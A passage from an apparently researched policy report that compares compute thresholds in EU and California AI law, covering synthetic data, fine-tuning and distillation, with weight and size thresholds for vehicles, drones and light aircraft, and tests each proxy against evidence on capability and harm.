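SB 53's list of what the count "shall include" doesn't mention synthetic data, but the word "include" leaves room for items not on the list. A company at 8.5 × 10^25 operations can therefore reasonably argue that it is not covered, though a prosecutor could make a weaker argument that it is.

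The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It excludes tests and red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave), because they only diagnose the model. It also excludes research that improved the model only through lessons people learned, so compute used for the abandoned attempt is not counted as long as none of its weights reached the final model. The case for excluding reward models is weaker. Epoch AI, in a post written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, points out that a reward model's quality directly affects what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and that companies may generate millions of responses to build one.

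Publicly available synthetic text doesn't count either, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. That makes sense for text gathered from the web, but the exemption also covers synthetic data that a developer publishes itself. If the company in the example published its synthetic data, its total would drop back to 8.5 × 10^25.

Compute outside pre-training used to be a small share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its act. By the time of the post, compute for training models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and generating synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 had used about 25 percent of that model's pre-training compute, an unusually high share. Developers have since started using models to write whole practice environments and to filter data, and the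 existing rules do not clearly cover these uses.

Epoch AI's outside estimates add pre-training and post-training compute without weighting and leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. Anyone who uses them to work out which models the EU covers will tend to count too few models.

Several real models may be close enough to 10^26 for this to matter. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post of December 5, backslashN (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 operations, often considerably less, including reinforcement learning. backslashN does not say how Anthropic treated synthetic data.

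### Margins of error and moments of counting

The 30 percent margin is wide compared with these disputes. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold. For any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be on the other side of the threshold. A drone rule with the same margin would treat a 320-gram drone as possibly weighing 250 grams. Near the threshold, a developer's assumptions can determine whether it notifies the Commission, which is one reason it must document them.

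Developers have to make the estimate before the main run begins, since they allocate chips well in advance. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the developer's notice to the Commission must give the figure to two significant digits and explain the method used to calculate it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life. The Commission treats everything the developer later does to a model as part of the same model, so one released at 9 × 10^24 can pass the threshold a year later through further training.

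California has no equivalent filing. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report, but it doesn't have to include the model's training compute. A developer that concludes its compute is below 10^26 doesn't have to file anything.

The EU's lower threshold of 10^23, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, uses a narrower count. It includes only compute that directly updates the model's parameters, so it excludes synthetic data generation. A developer may therefore have to keep two totals for one model.

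### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Many companies take a model that someone else has released and train it further. A rule that counts training operations has to specify whether the operations used to train the original model count toward the company's total.

The Commission treats a company that modifies another's general-purpose model as the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The threshold is a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number, though simpler, would treat the same modification differently depending on the size of the original.

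If the original model carries systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties. Otherwise the company has to document only the modification.

Often the second company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original took. The Commission then uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. These fallbacks can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations and its developer published the figure, others can use up to 2 × 10^25 to modify it, but only a sixth as much if the developer kept the figure secret.

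The Commission concedes that few modifications now reach the one-third threshold. Some that fall short still change a model considerably. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning with about a fifth of the compute it had used to pre-train the base model. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent. If another company had done the same to DeepSeek's base model, it would have stayed under the threshold. But the threshold is only indicative. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could still treat such a company as a provider, with little warning.

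Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest a lower fraction. In the data they examined, fine-tuning improved performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent, once it used 14.4 percent of the original training compute. They wanted the United States to count fine-tuning toward the threshold in President Biden's executive order whenever it exceeded 15 percent of the original compute. They thought the order's text left unclear whether fine-tuning counted, but Epoch AI reads it as covering pre-training and post-training together.

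California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. A copy fine-tuned with fewer operations would have counted as a "derivative," which the original developer's safety testing had to take into account, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill treated a model fine-tuned for $50,000 as neither a covered model nor a derivative.

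SB 53 dropped the separate line and left an ambiguity. Its definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later changes the developer makes to "a preceding foundation model," which seems to include someone else's model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, reads it that way, which is why Airbnb's use of the Chinese model Qwen looked like a problem. But the definition of a frontier developer covers only a person who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. Airbnb has used far fewer than 10^26 operations of its own, so it has a good argument that it is not a frontier developer.

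That reading protects Airbnb but leaves a gap. Suppose one company releases an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25. The result, at 1.1 × 10^26, is a frontier model. Neither company would be a frontier developer under California's law, because the first never trained a frontier model and the second did not use enough compute itself. Nobody would have to publish a report or disclose an incident.

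If the original company's compute counts, the second company needs to know the amount. Curl notes that Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen. California's statute has no fallback number like the Commission's, so neither the second company nor the attorney general could calculate the total.

### Distillation

Distillation uses compute in three steps: training the larger "teacher" model, running it to produce outputs, and training the smaller "student" on them. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. If that ratio held for a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the student would need about 9 × 10^24, below both California's threshold and the EU's. The ratio probably won't carry over exactly to today's far larger models, but even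 a student that needed ten times as much would stay under California's threshold of 10^26.

The Commission counts the compute used to train the student and, unless the outputs are public, the compute used to run the teacher, but not the compute used to train the teacher. But if a developer starts from another model's weights, or merges several models into one, the compute behind those weights counts in full. In the worked example, the company's earlier model only wrote training text, so the 4.8 × 10^25 operations used to train it did not count. If the company had started the new model from the earlier model's weights, those operations would have counted, and the total would have been 15.3 × 10^25.

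Curl thinks California may need to fix this by counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. But a company can distill one very large teacher into dozens of students, and counting the teacher in full would make every one of them a frontier model, even a tiny one that sorts email on a phone. Regulators would also have to decide how much of a teacher's output a student must learn from before the teacher counts, since any model trained on recent web pages has learned from a good deal of text that other models generated.

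Pistillo and Villalobos would multiply the student's own count by up to about ten, because learning from another model can cut the compute needed by up to about that factor. The student with 9 × 10^24 operations could then count as having used as many as 9 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold but under California's. This method would avoid the need to trace the teacher's history. But the multiplier is an upper limit, so applying it to every student would overstate the compute for most of them.

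New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, took a simpler approach and explicitly covered distilled models. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes it as applying to smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build. At the rental price assumed earlier, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the clause would have covered a serious effort to copy a frontier model but not the email sorter. Using the clause still required someone to know that the teacher model was a frontier model.

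New York removed the clause in its March 2026 amendments, which replaced the state's definition with California's, according to the Center for Data Innovation. A draft federal bill uses the same threshold. Under California's wording, a company that trains its own teacher model with more than 10^26 operations is still a frontier developer even if it releases only the student, but it need not publish a transparency report for the student. A company that distills someone else's teacher doesn't become a frontier developer. The European Commission can still designate the student as posing systemic risk, whatever its operation count.

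## Checking weight, mass and category against harm

An inspector can weigh a truck or a drone and get an undisputed figure, but that figure helps a safety regulator only if heavier products do more harm to people. The evidence is best for cars, because police record millions of collisions and researchers can look up what most of the vehicles weighed. The evidence for drones comes from laboratory tests and a small number of recorded accidents. For light aircraft, even accident rates are hard to compare fairly.

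### Weight and the people in the other car

For *Pounds that Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2011) collected police reports of crashes in eight US states from 1989 to 2005. They matched each vehicle to its curb weight, which includes fuel but no people or cargo. This gave them 4.8 million vehicles in two-vehicle crashes, 2.8 million of them with complete records. They excluded heavy trucks. Someone died in 0.19 percent of the vehicles.

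Each vehicle entered the data twice, once as the "striking" vehicle and once as the "struck" one, regardless of fault. When the striking vehicle was 1,000 pounds heavier, the chance of a death in the struck vehicle was 47 percent higher. The estimate adjusts for the struck vehicle's own weight, the weather, the time, the city, the road type, seat belt use, and the drivers' age and sex.

The size of the effect fits the physics. If two cars of 3,076 pounds, the average in the data, collide head-on and lock together, each changes speed by half the closing speed. If one car weighs 1,000 pounds more, the lighter car changes speed by 57 percent of the closing speed, 14 percent more than in the equal-weight crash. Deaths would rise by about 47 percent if the risk of dying grew with roughly the cube of the change in speed.

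The main rival explanation is that people who buy heavy vehicles drive more dangerously. Anderson and Auffhammer tested it in three ways:

- They looked at collisions between vehicles of equal weight. If heavy vehicles attracted reckless drivers, these crashes would be deadlier when both vehicles were heavy, but they were not.
- They compared vehicles of the same make and model, whose buyers should be similar, and the effect remained.
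- They used the number of people in the striking vehicle as a source of extra weight that has little to do with the choice of vehicle. The estimate was close to the original one.

Missing data could also have distorted the result, since the study had weights for only about 64 percent of the vehicles. But the estimate was 46 to 51 percent in the four states with the least missing data and 44 percent in the four with the most.

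The added risk rose in nearly a straight line with weight, at least between 2,400 and 4,500 pounds, a range that included more than 80 percent of the vehicles. That makes weight a good proxy for this harm, but it gives a regulator no natural cutoff, because the 4,000th pound adds about as much danger as the 3,000th. A charge that rises with every pound would match the harm better than a threshold, and Anderson and Auffhammer considered a per-mile tax that varied with weight.

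Weight explained only about half the extra danger from light trucks, the US statistical category for pickups, SUVs and minivans. Light trucks raised the chance of a death in the other vehicle by 0.18 percentage points before the researchers controlled for weight and by 0.09 points afterward. The remaining risk may have come from stiff frames, high bumpers or the people who buy such vehicles. The three checks on driver behavior covered the weight estimate but not the light-truck estimate.

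The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a research group funded by insurers. Its study *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits — but substantial dangers* (2025) compares crashes between vehicles one to four years old in 2011–16 with those in 2017–22. The average vehicle weighed 4,000 pounds. The table shows how 500 extra pounds changed the number of drivers killed per million registered vehicles per year, for vehicles below and above that average.

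| Vehicle that gains 500 pounds | Deaths among its own drivers | Deaths among drivers of cars it collides with |
|---|---|---|
| Car under 4,000 lb | 17 fewer | At most 1 more |
| SUV under 4,000 lb | 13 fewer | 1 more |
| Pickup under 4,000 lb | Less than 1 fewer | 4 more |
| Car over 4,000 lb | 2 more | 2 more |
| SUV over 4,000 lb | Less than 1 more | 2 more |
| Pickup over 4,000 lb | Less than 1 fewer | 7 more |

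For most light vehicles, extra weight protects the people inside and adds little danger for others. In vehicles heavier than average, it protects almost nobody and endangers people in other cars. The 4,000-pound dividing point is not a safety threshold. Sam Monfort, who led the study, said the researchers chose it only because it was the average. A heavy vehicle is dangerous mostly because it tends to hit lighter ones, so the dividing point would move if the whole fleet got heavier.

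The IIHS rates are harder to interpret than Anderson and Auffhammer's. Monfort's *Crash incompatibility between cars, SUVs, and pickups in 2017-2022* includes only crashes in which at least one driver died, and IIHS divided the deaths by the number of registered vehicles. A pickup that is driven more miles, or more miles on fast rural roads, will therefore look more dangerous even if each collision is no worse. The row for light pickups is also based on very few vehicles, since 97 percent of late-model pickups weighed more than 4,000 pounds in 2017–22.

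The same study contains good evidence that design can reduce harm without reducing weight. The energy-absorbing structures of older SUVs and pickups sat too high to meet those of a car, so the larger vehicle rode up over the car's hood. From 2009, manufacturers lowered or redesigned these structures under a voluntary agreement, and they also made cars stronger. In 2011–16, SUVs of more than 5,000 pounds killed the drivers of cars they collided with at 1.9 times the rate that other cars did, but in 2017–22 they did so at only 1.2 times the rate. A 5,000-pound threshold would have treated both generations of SUV the same.

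### Front-end height and pedestrians

A pedestrian is so much lighter than any car that the car's exact weight hardly affects the pedestrian's speed change in a collision. By the collision formula M/(M + m), where M is the vehicle's mass and m is the mass of what it hits, doubling the vehicle's mass from 1,500 to 3,000 kilograms raises the speed change of a 70-kilogram pedestrian from 95.5 to 97.7 percent of the closing speed. The same doubling raises the speed change of an 1,800-kilogram car from 45 to 62 percent.

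Where the vehicle strikes the body matters more. A low car hits the legs and carries the person onto the hood, while a tall one hits the torso or head and may knock the person down and under it. *Relevant vehicle front-end components for pedestrian laboratory testing* (Mueller and Jermakian, 2026) traced injuries in Michigan crashes from 2015 to 2024 to the vehicle parts that caused them. With the tallest vehicles, head and torso injuries commonly came from the grille, headlights and front edge of the hood. With lower vehicles, head injuries came mainly from the top of the hood and the windshield.

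*The Effect of Front-end Vehicle Height on Pedestrian Death Risk* (Tyndall, 2024) compared vehicle height and weight directly. Tyndall combined US police-reported crashes from 2016 to 2021 that involved one vehicle and one pedestrian with vehicle dimensions from a Canadian government database. The database doesn't list hood height, so Tyndall approximated it by the distance from the ground to the bottom of the front side window.

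After Tyndall controlled for speed, light, speed limit and the people involved, compact SUVs were 63 percent more likely than cars to kill a pedestrian they hit. The raw death rates are misleadingly close, at 8.8 percent for compact SUVs and 8.5 percent for cars. Speed is the biggest confounder, since going from 30 to 40 miles per hour more than doubled the risk of death.

With the same controls, an extra 10 centimeters of front-end height was associated with a 22 percent higher risk of death, and an extra 100 kilograms of weight with a 6.6 percent higher risk. The risk was 53 percent higher at the 75th percentile of height than at the 25th, and 35 percent higher for the same comparison by weight. When Tyndall included height, weight and body type in one model, only height remained statistically significant.

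That last result is uncertain because height and weight had a correlation of 0.78, which makes their effects hard to separate, and only 308 pedestrians in the sample died. Tyndall's standard errors imply a 95 percent range for 10 centimeters of height that runs from almost no effect to about 55 percent higher risk. The range for 100 kilograms of weight runs from 5 percent lower risk to 9 percent higher, which includes the 6.6 percent increase Tyndall found when the model left out height.

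The sample had also shrunk from 13,783 crashes to 3,375, mostly because police had not recorded the vehicle's speed or details. In the remaining crashes, 9.1 percent of pedestrians died, compared with 6.7 percent in the full sample. Tyndall suggests that officers fill in the form more carefully when someone has died.

Larger studies point the same way. Hu, Monfort and Cicchino (2024), in *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity*, studied 17,897 crashes in seven states and measured 2,958 vehicle models from photographs taken in profile. They compared each group with vehicles that had low, sloping front ends:

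- Tall front ends raised the risk of death by about 45 percent, whether blunt or sloped.
- Medium-height front ends raised it by 26 percent if they were blunt.

According to Claims Journal (2023), an insurance news site, a "tall" hood was more than 40 inches high and a "low" hood was 30 inches or less. A rule based only on a 40-inch threshold would miss blunt vehicles with hoods just below it.

The European Transport Safety Council's *Two new studies underline road safety risk of ever-larger cars* (2026) summarizes the New York Times's June 2026 analysis of federal crash records. Each extra inch of hood height was associated with 2.8 percent higher odds of death, or about 11 percent for 10 centimeters, which is half of Tyndall's estimate. The newspaper attributed 200 to 400 additional US pedestrian deaths a year to the growth of trucks and SUVs. Tyndall estimated that capping front ends at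 1.25 meters would save 509 lives a year. The two figures measure different things, but both are a small share of the 7,400 pedestrians killed in 2021.

Vehicle height also makes speed more dangerous. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024) draws on 202 crashes with pedestrians aged 16 or older. At 15 miles per hour, the risk of serious injury was 9 percent for pedestrians hit by a car of median height and 11 percent for those hit by a pickup of median height, whose front end was 13 inches taller. At 35 miles per hour, the risks were 52 percent and 91 percent. Deaths followed a similar pattern, but the sample was too small for it to be statistically significant.

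Electric cars come close to a natural experiment on weight, because batteries make a car heavier without changing its shape much. Wadud (2025), in *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles*, analyzed 53,090 pedestrian casualties in Great Britain from 2019 to 2022 and found that electric cars were no more likely than gasoline and diesel cars to cause a severe or fatal injury. Electric cars are about 0.3 metric tons heavier, according to the University of Leeds' *EVs are 'just as safe for pedestrians' as petrol or diesel cars*. If Tyndall's estimate for weight alone reflected cause and effect, that much extra weight would raise the odds of death by about 20 percent. In the British data, large SUVs raised the odds of a severe injury by 16 percent.

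The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of weight, because electric cars are newer than the rest of the fleet and more often have automatic braking, which lowers the speed at impact. Wadud thinks this may have canceled out a real effect of weight, but we can't tell from the data whether it did.

Together, the studies suggest that mass better predicts harm to people in other cars, while front-end height better predicts harm to people on foot. Front-end height matters most for short people. In Tyndall's data, an extra 10 centimeters raised the risk of death by 19 percent for men, 31 percent for women and 81 percent for children. A regulator trying to protect children near schools would do better to limit hood height than weight.

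These studies don't test the thresholds in the truck rules. Anderson and Auffhammer's vehicles weighed at most 6,000 pounds, and Tyndall's heaviest weighed about 6,900. The federal carrier rules start at 10,001 pounds, measured by weight rating or loaded weight instead of curb weight. The physics suggests that a 9,000-pound truck and an 11,000-pound truck of the same shape would do almost the same harm to a pedestrian.

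### Drones that fall on people

The 250-gram threshold for drones came from a calculation that treated a falling drone as a rigid object and estimated its lethality from old data on fragments and debris. The FAA later sponsored a group of universities, the Alliance for System Safety of UAS through Research Excellence (ASSURE), to test real drones.

The slides from its first ground study, ASSURE (2017), list three ways a drone can injure someone: a blunt blow, cuts from the propellers, and penetration by a sharp part. Blunt blows contributed most to deaths. The researchers compared a 2.69-pound DJI Phantom 3 with pieces of wood and steel. A drone flexes on impact and keeps much of its energy, while wood and metal barely deform and transfer most of theirs to the person.

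Drones also fall more slowly than dense debris of equal mass because they have more drag. Stockwell and Schulman assumed a blunt shape and an area of 0.03 square meters. With those values, a 1.22-kilogram drone, about the weight of that Phantom, lands at about 25 meters per second with 390 joules of energy after falling 120 meters. A steel ball of the same mass dropped from the same height lands at about 46 meters per second with 1,300 joules, more than three times as much, even before accounting for any flexing on impact.

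After an FAA-sponsored peer review, ASSURE's *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation Phase II* tried to fill gaps that the first study had exposed and turn these findings into a test method. AIN (2019) reported that the researchers ran more than 512 impact tests and simulations in 18 months. They used 16 kinds of drone, along with batteries, wooden blocks and other objects weighing from 0.71 to 13.2 pounds, and concluded that worst-case impacts are very hard to achieve. In the University of Alabama in Huntsville's announcement, ASSURE's director called the older fatality data "overly conservative" and largely inapplicable to elastic drones.

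The tests support the general direction of Stockwell and Schulman's criticism of the 250-gram figure. DJI's employees had guessed that a drone might deliver only a third of its energy, and the tests confirm that a drone delivers less energy than a rigid object does. The lightest object tested weighed 322 grams, so the results do not directly check the threshold.

They also show why mass is an imperfect proxy for harm, even with drones. Two drones of the same weight can injure people very differently if one has a foam body and the other carries a dense camera. According to the 2017 slides, payloads can be more hazardous than the drone because they are stiffer and have less drag. Mass is an even weaker proxy for the risk of cuts, which depends on whether the propellers have guards.

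The accident record offers another check. Stockwell and Schulman wrote that by late 2016 nobody had reported a death from an impact with the kinds of small drone then in popular use, despite an estimated tens of millions of flight hours. Suppose the total was 20 million hours. Most of these drones were well above 250 grams, so on the old lethality curve almost every blow to the head would have been fatal. The task force's formula then gives:

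0.02 × 0.0039 × 0.2 × 1 ÷ 100 = 1.6 × 10^-7 deaths per flight hour

That implies about three deaths in 20 million hours, and the chance of seeing none would be about 4 percent. With the corrected target area of 0.1 square meters, the formula implies about 16 deaths. Some of its inputs must have been too pessimistic for ordinary flying, but the record doesn't show which ones. Pilots mostly fly away from crowds, drones may fail less often than once in 100 hours, and impacts may be less lethal than the curve implies.

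The flight hours are a manufacturer's estimate, and the record would miss unreported deaths. Even so, the tests and accidents offer little support for justifying the 250-gram threshold by deaths on the ground.

### Drones that hit aircraft

When a drone and an aircraft collide, most of the speed comes from the aircraft. Air resistance limits a falling 249-gram drone to about 80 joules, the figure behind the registration threshold, but that limit doesn't apply when an aircraft hits the drone. At 100 knots, a typical speed for a light helicopter, the collision energy is about 330 joules. At 250 knots, the general US speed limit below 10,000 feet, it is about 2,060 joules, or 26 times the threshold figure. A drone would have to weigh less than 10 grams to stay under 80 joules at that speed.

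The 80-joule tolerance is for a human head, so it does not apply to an aircraft wing. But the comparison shows that a weight limit based on drones falling on people does not correspond to any particular level of harm in a mid-air collision.

ASSURE's first mid-air collision study appeared in November 2017. According to Aviation Today (2017), the researchers identified the most likely collisions based on where drones and aircraft operate, and chose commercial jets, business jets and small drones to match. *Weighing the Damages* (Werfelman, 2017) reported the main finding, that a drone can do more damage to an aircraft than a bird of the same weight because its motors, batteries and other parts are rigid.

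This weakens some task force members' argument for a higher threshold, which relied on the rarity of fatal bird strikes. The birds in those strikes averaged four pounds, about seven times the weight of a 250-gram drone, so the records are still somewhat reassuring about the smallest drones but much less so about a four-pound drone.

The apparent conflict between the two sets of ASSURE tests comes from what they compared drones with. Drones are softer than steel and harder than birds, so they looked milder in the ground studies, which compared them with debris, and worse in the mid-air study, which compared them with birds. Researchers choose the comparison based on the older data the regulator had been relying on, which covered debris for people on the ground and birds for aircraft.

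A later study, ASSURE (2022), built a detailed computer model of a light helicopter and simulated collisions with drones weighing 2.7 to 55 pounds. The lightest weighed about five times the registration threshold of 250 grams, so evidence from real collisions matters more for drones near the threshold.

On January 9, 2025, while crews were fighting the Palisades Fire near Los Angeles, Peter Akemann launched a drone from the roof of a parking structure in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage, according to court documents cited by DroneXL (2025). The drone flew about 2,500 meters, and Akemann lost sight of it. It struck the left wing of a Super Scooper, a firefighting airplane that the government of Quebec had sent, and made a hole of about 3 by 6 inches. The two crew members landed safely.

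The airplane was out of service for about five days, according to Winton and Fry of the Los Angeles Times, and repairs cost roughly $65,000, according to Hollister of The Verge. The Justice Department announced that Akemann would plead guilty to a misdemeanor, unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft.

Hollister identified the drone as a DJI Mini 3 Pro, and the FBI's photograph shows the wreck of a DJI Mini. DJI designs its Mini drones to weigh about 250 grams, but owners can add a larger battery or accessories, so this drone's weight on the day is uncertain. If it was below the American registration threshold, a hobbyist could legally fly it without registering it.

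The collision shows that a very small drone can take an aircraft out of service, which is a serious harm during a wildfire and one that the 2015 calculation did not include. Nobody was hurt, and a single collision can't establish how often such drones damage aircraft. A lower weight limit would be a poor remedy. The flight was dangerous because the drone was in restricted airspace and out of its pilot's sight, and rules already prohibited both for drones of any weight.

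### Light aircraft sorted by category

The US light-sport category uses stall speed and number of seats to decide which airplanes can skip conventional certification. A fair test of these criteria would compare fatal accidents per flight hour in light-sport airplanes and in conventionally certified small airplanes. Stockwell and Schulman cite an Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association figure of 1.33 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours for general aviation as a whole, but several problems prevent a simple comparison.

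If light-sport airplanes crash more often than other general aviation aircraft, the cause may be less training, poorer pilot health or the airplanes themselves. A sport pilot can qualify with 20 hours of training, half the minimum for a private pilot, and can usually fly with a driver's license in place of an FAA medical certificate. General aviation also includes business trips by professional crews, which are much safer than weekend flying, so researchers should compare only the personal flying in each group.

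The number of hours flown is also uncertain. Airlines log every flight, but the FAA estimates the hours of private aircraft from a survey of their owners. If light-sport owners fly 30 percent more than the survey suggests, the calculated accident rate is 30 percent too high.

The small number of accidents makes these checks less reliable. Suppose light-sport airplanes fly 200,000 hours a year. At the general aviation rate they would have about 13 fatal accidents in five years, and chance alone could easily produce anything from 7 to 21. A category that was 50 percent more dangerous would have about 20, which is within that range. An agency that relied on accident statistics might need a decade or more to notice the difference, and by then the airplanes would have changed. The older record comes mostly from two-seaters with a stall speed of 45 knots or less, which are a poor guide to the four-seaters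 that can now qualify.

Physics explains the severity of crashes more clearly than their frequency. An airplane that lands slowly hits a field or fence with less energy, so its occupants are more likely to survive a forced landing. Stockwell and Schulman note, however, that the most common causes of general aviation accidents are loss of control and flying a working airplane into the ground. A low stall speed does little to prevent the second kind of accident.

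A low stall speed can predict milder crashes but also more frequent ones, because it can make loss of control more likely. Pilots usually approach a runway at about 1.3 times the stall speed. An airplane that stalls at 45 knots therefore approaches at about 58, a margin of 13 or 14 knots, while one that stalls at 61 approaches at about 79, a margin of 18. A gust that suddenly takes away 15 knots of airspeed would stall the first airplane but not the second.

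### How often products crash

The studies of cars and drones mostly start from a collision and ask how bad it was. The total harm also depends on how many collisions there are:

deaths caused per year = miles driven × collisions per mile × deaths per collision

Weight strongly affects the last factor when the victim is in another car, but its effect on collisions per mile is less certain. Anderson and Auffhammer cite a 1984 study of three states in which 4,000-pound vehicles had accident rates 39 percent higher than those of 2,000-pound vehicles after controlling for the driver's age. Heavier vehicles take longer to stop, but careless drivers may also prefer them, and drivers who feel safer may take more risks. Anderson and Auffhammer therefore treat their 47 percent as a lower bound.

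Weight doesn't determine how far or where people drive. In Wadud's British data, hybrids hit 120 pedestrians per billion miles from 2019 to 2023, against 59 for gasoline and diesel cars, though injuries from hybrids were less severe. Wadud's likely explanation for the higher rate is that many hybrids are taxis, which work in city centers with many pedestrians and drive farther than the mileage estimates assume. A weight threshold would exempt a light taxi driven 12 hours a day but cover a heavy pickup driven only on Sundays.

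The same problem affects drones. Stockwell and Schulman point out that a modern drone is essentially a consumer electronic product. The task force assumed that a drone crashes once every 100 hours, but printers fail about once every 2,000 hours and disk drives about once every 100,000. If drone hardware is nearly as reliable as a printer, most crashes come from pilot error, which adding or removing a gram does not affect.

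## Checking compute thresholds against capability and harm

Researchers can compare vehicle weights with deaths directly, because police record both. To check a compute threshold, they have to find out first whether models trained with more operations are more capable, and then whether more capable models do more harm. They have test scores for hundreds of models to help answer the first question, but little more than a list of incidents for the second.

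### How well compute predicts test scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They controlled for developer and release period, in effect comparing models of about the same age from the same company. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50 percent to 69 percent.

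Compute accounted for 32 percent of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45 percent among the 122 models from ten major developers. Depending on the sample, another 32 to 47 percent came from differences between individual models that compute, date and developer did not explain. A model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as many operations as one at the 5th. A legislator choosing between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations is considering a much narrower range, where compute will usually explain less of the variation.

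Efficiency varied widely even within one company and period. Models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of each operation as those at the 10th, so a model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26. Some of that spread is probably estimation error, since developers keep many compute figures secret.

The compute needed to reach a given score also fell over time, by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. About 1.3 × 10^25 operations, close to the EU's threshold, were then enough to reach a score that had taken 10^26 in early 2023. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, efficiency improved 11-fold and the spread between models was 186-fold. Frontier AI laws mostly address particular abilities, such as hacking, and the mathematics results suggest that compute predicts those less well than it predicts general knowledge.

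The study's results for the best models are more favorable to compute thresholds. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 percent of the best model's performance in the first period to compute, and 88 percent in the last. The second figure depends on GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. The researchers estimate that GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B. By the token formula, Llama 2 took about 8.4 × 10^23 operations, so GPT-4.5 would have taken about 4 × 10^27. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a cluster of 100,000 such chips would need more than three years for that. The estimate is almost certainly too high, and with a lower one, better methods would account for more of the improvement.

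The Epoch Capabilities Index allows comparisons with newer models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assume that:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results, which in 2025 were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The calculation uses neither compute nor release date, so any relationship between the index and compute comes from the benchmark scores.

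The table below pairs Epoch AI's scores with compute figures calculated from developers' disclosures using the token formula. The R1 figure includes an extra 20% for reinforcement learning. The table includes Grok 3 because, according to the Center for Data Innovation, it was the first model to pass 10^26.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | July 2023 | 8 × 10^23 | 113.6 |
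| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 8 × 10^23 | 131.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 139.7 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | More than 10^26 | 139.1 |

The scores have margins of error of a few points, so Phi-4 roughly tied with Llama 3.1 using a forty-fifth of the compute, and R1 tied with Grok 3 using at most a twenty-fifth. The EU's presumption covers the larger model in each pair but not the smaller one. Phi-4 also scored 17 points higher than Llama 2 with the same compute, a difference nearly three-quarters as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Some of Phi-4's efficiency came from training partly on text written by GPT-4o, whose own training compute is not in Phi-4's total.

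Compute predicts capability much better within a single family of models. Meta trained the Llama 2 models on the same amount of text, so compute rose in proportion to the number of parameters. The versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 98, 106 and 114. The 34-billion version scored slightly below the 13-billion one, but the difference was within the margin of error. The relationship weakens when developers use different data and methods, as competing companies do.

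Pooling models from many years makes compute look like a better predictor of capability than it is. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) ranked 757 models by capability and by release date and found a correlation of 0.88 between the two rankings. Compute also grew over those years, so some of its apparent effect on capability comes from other improvements made over time. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores rose with compute but that newer models beat older ones trained with the same amount. That analysis left out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no compute estimates.

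### Reasoning training and computation at the time of use

Epoch AI argues that operations used for different purposes no longer contribute equally to capability. Its main example is OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that o1 was built on GPT-4o with extra training that took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

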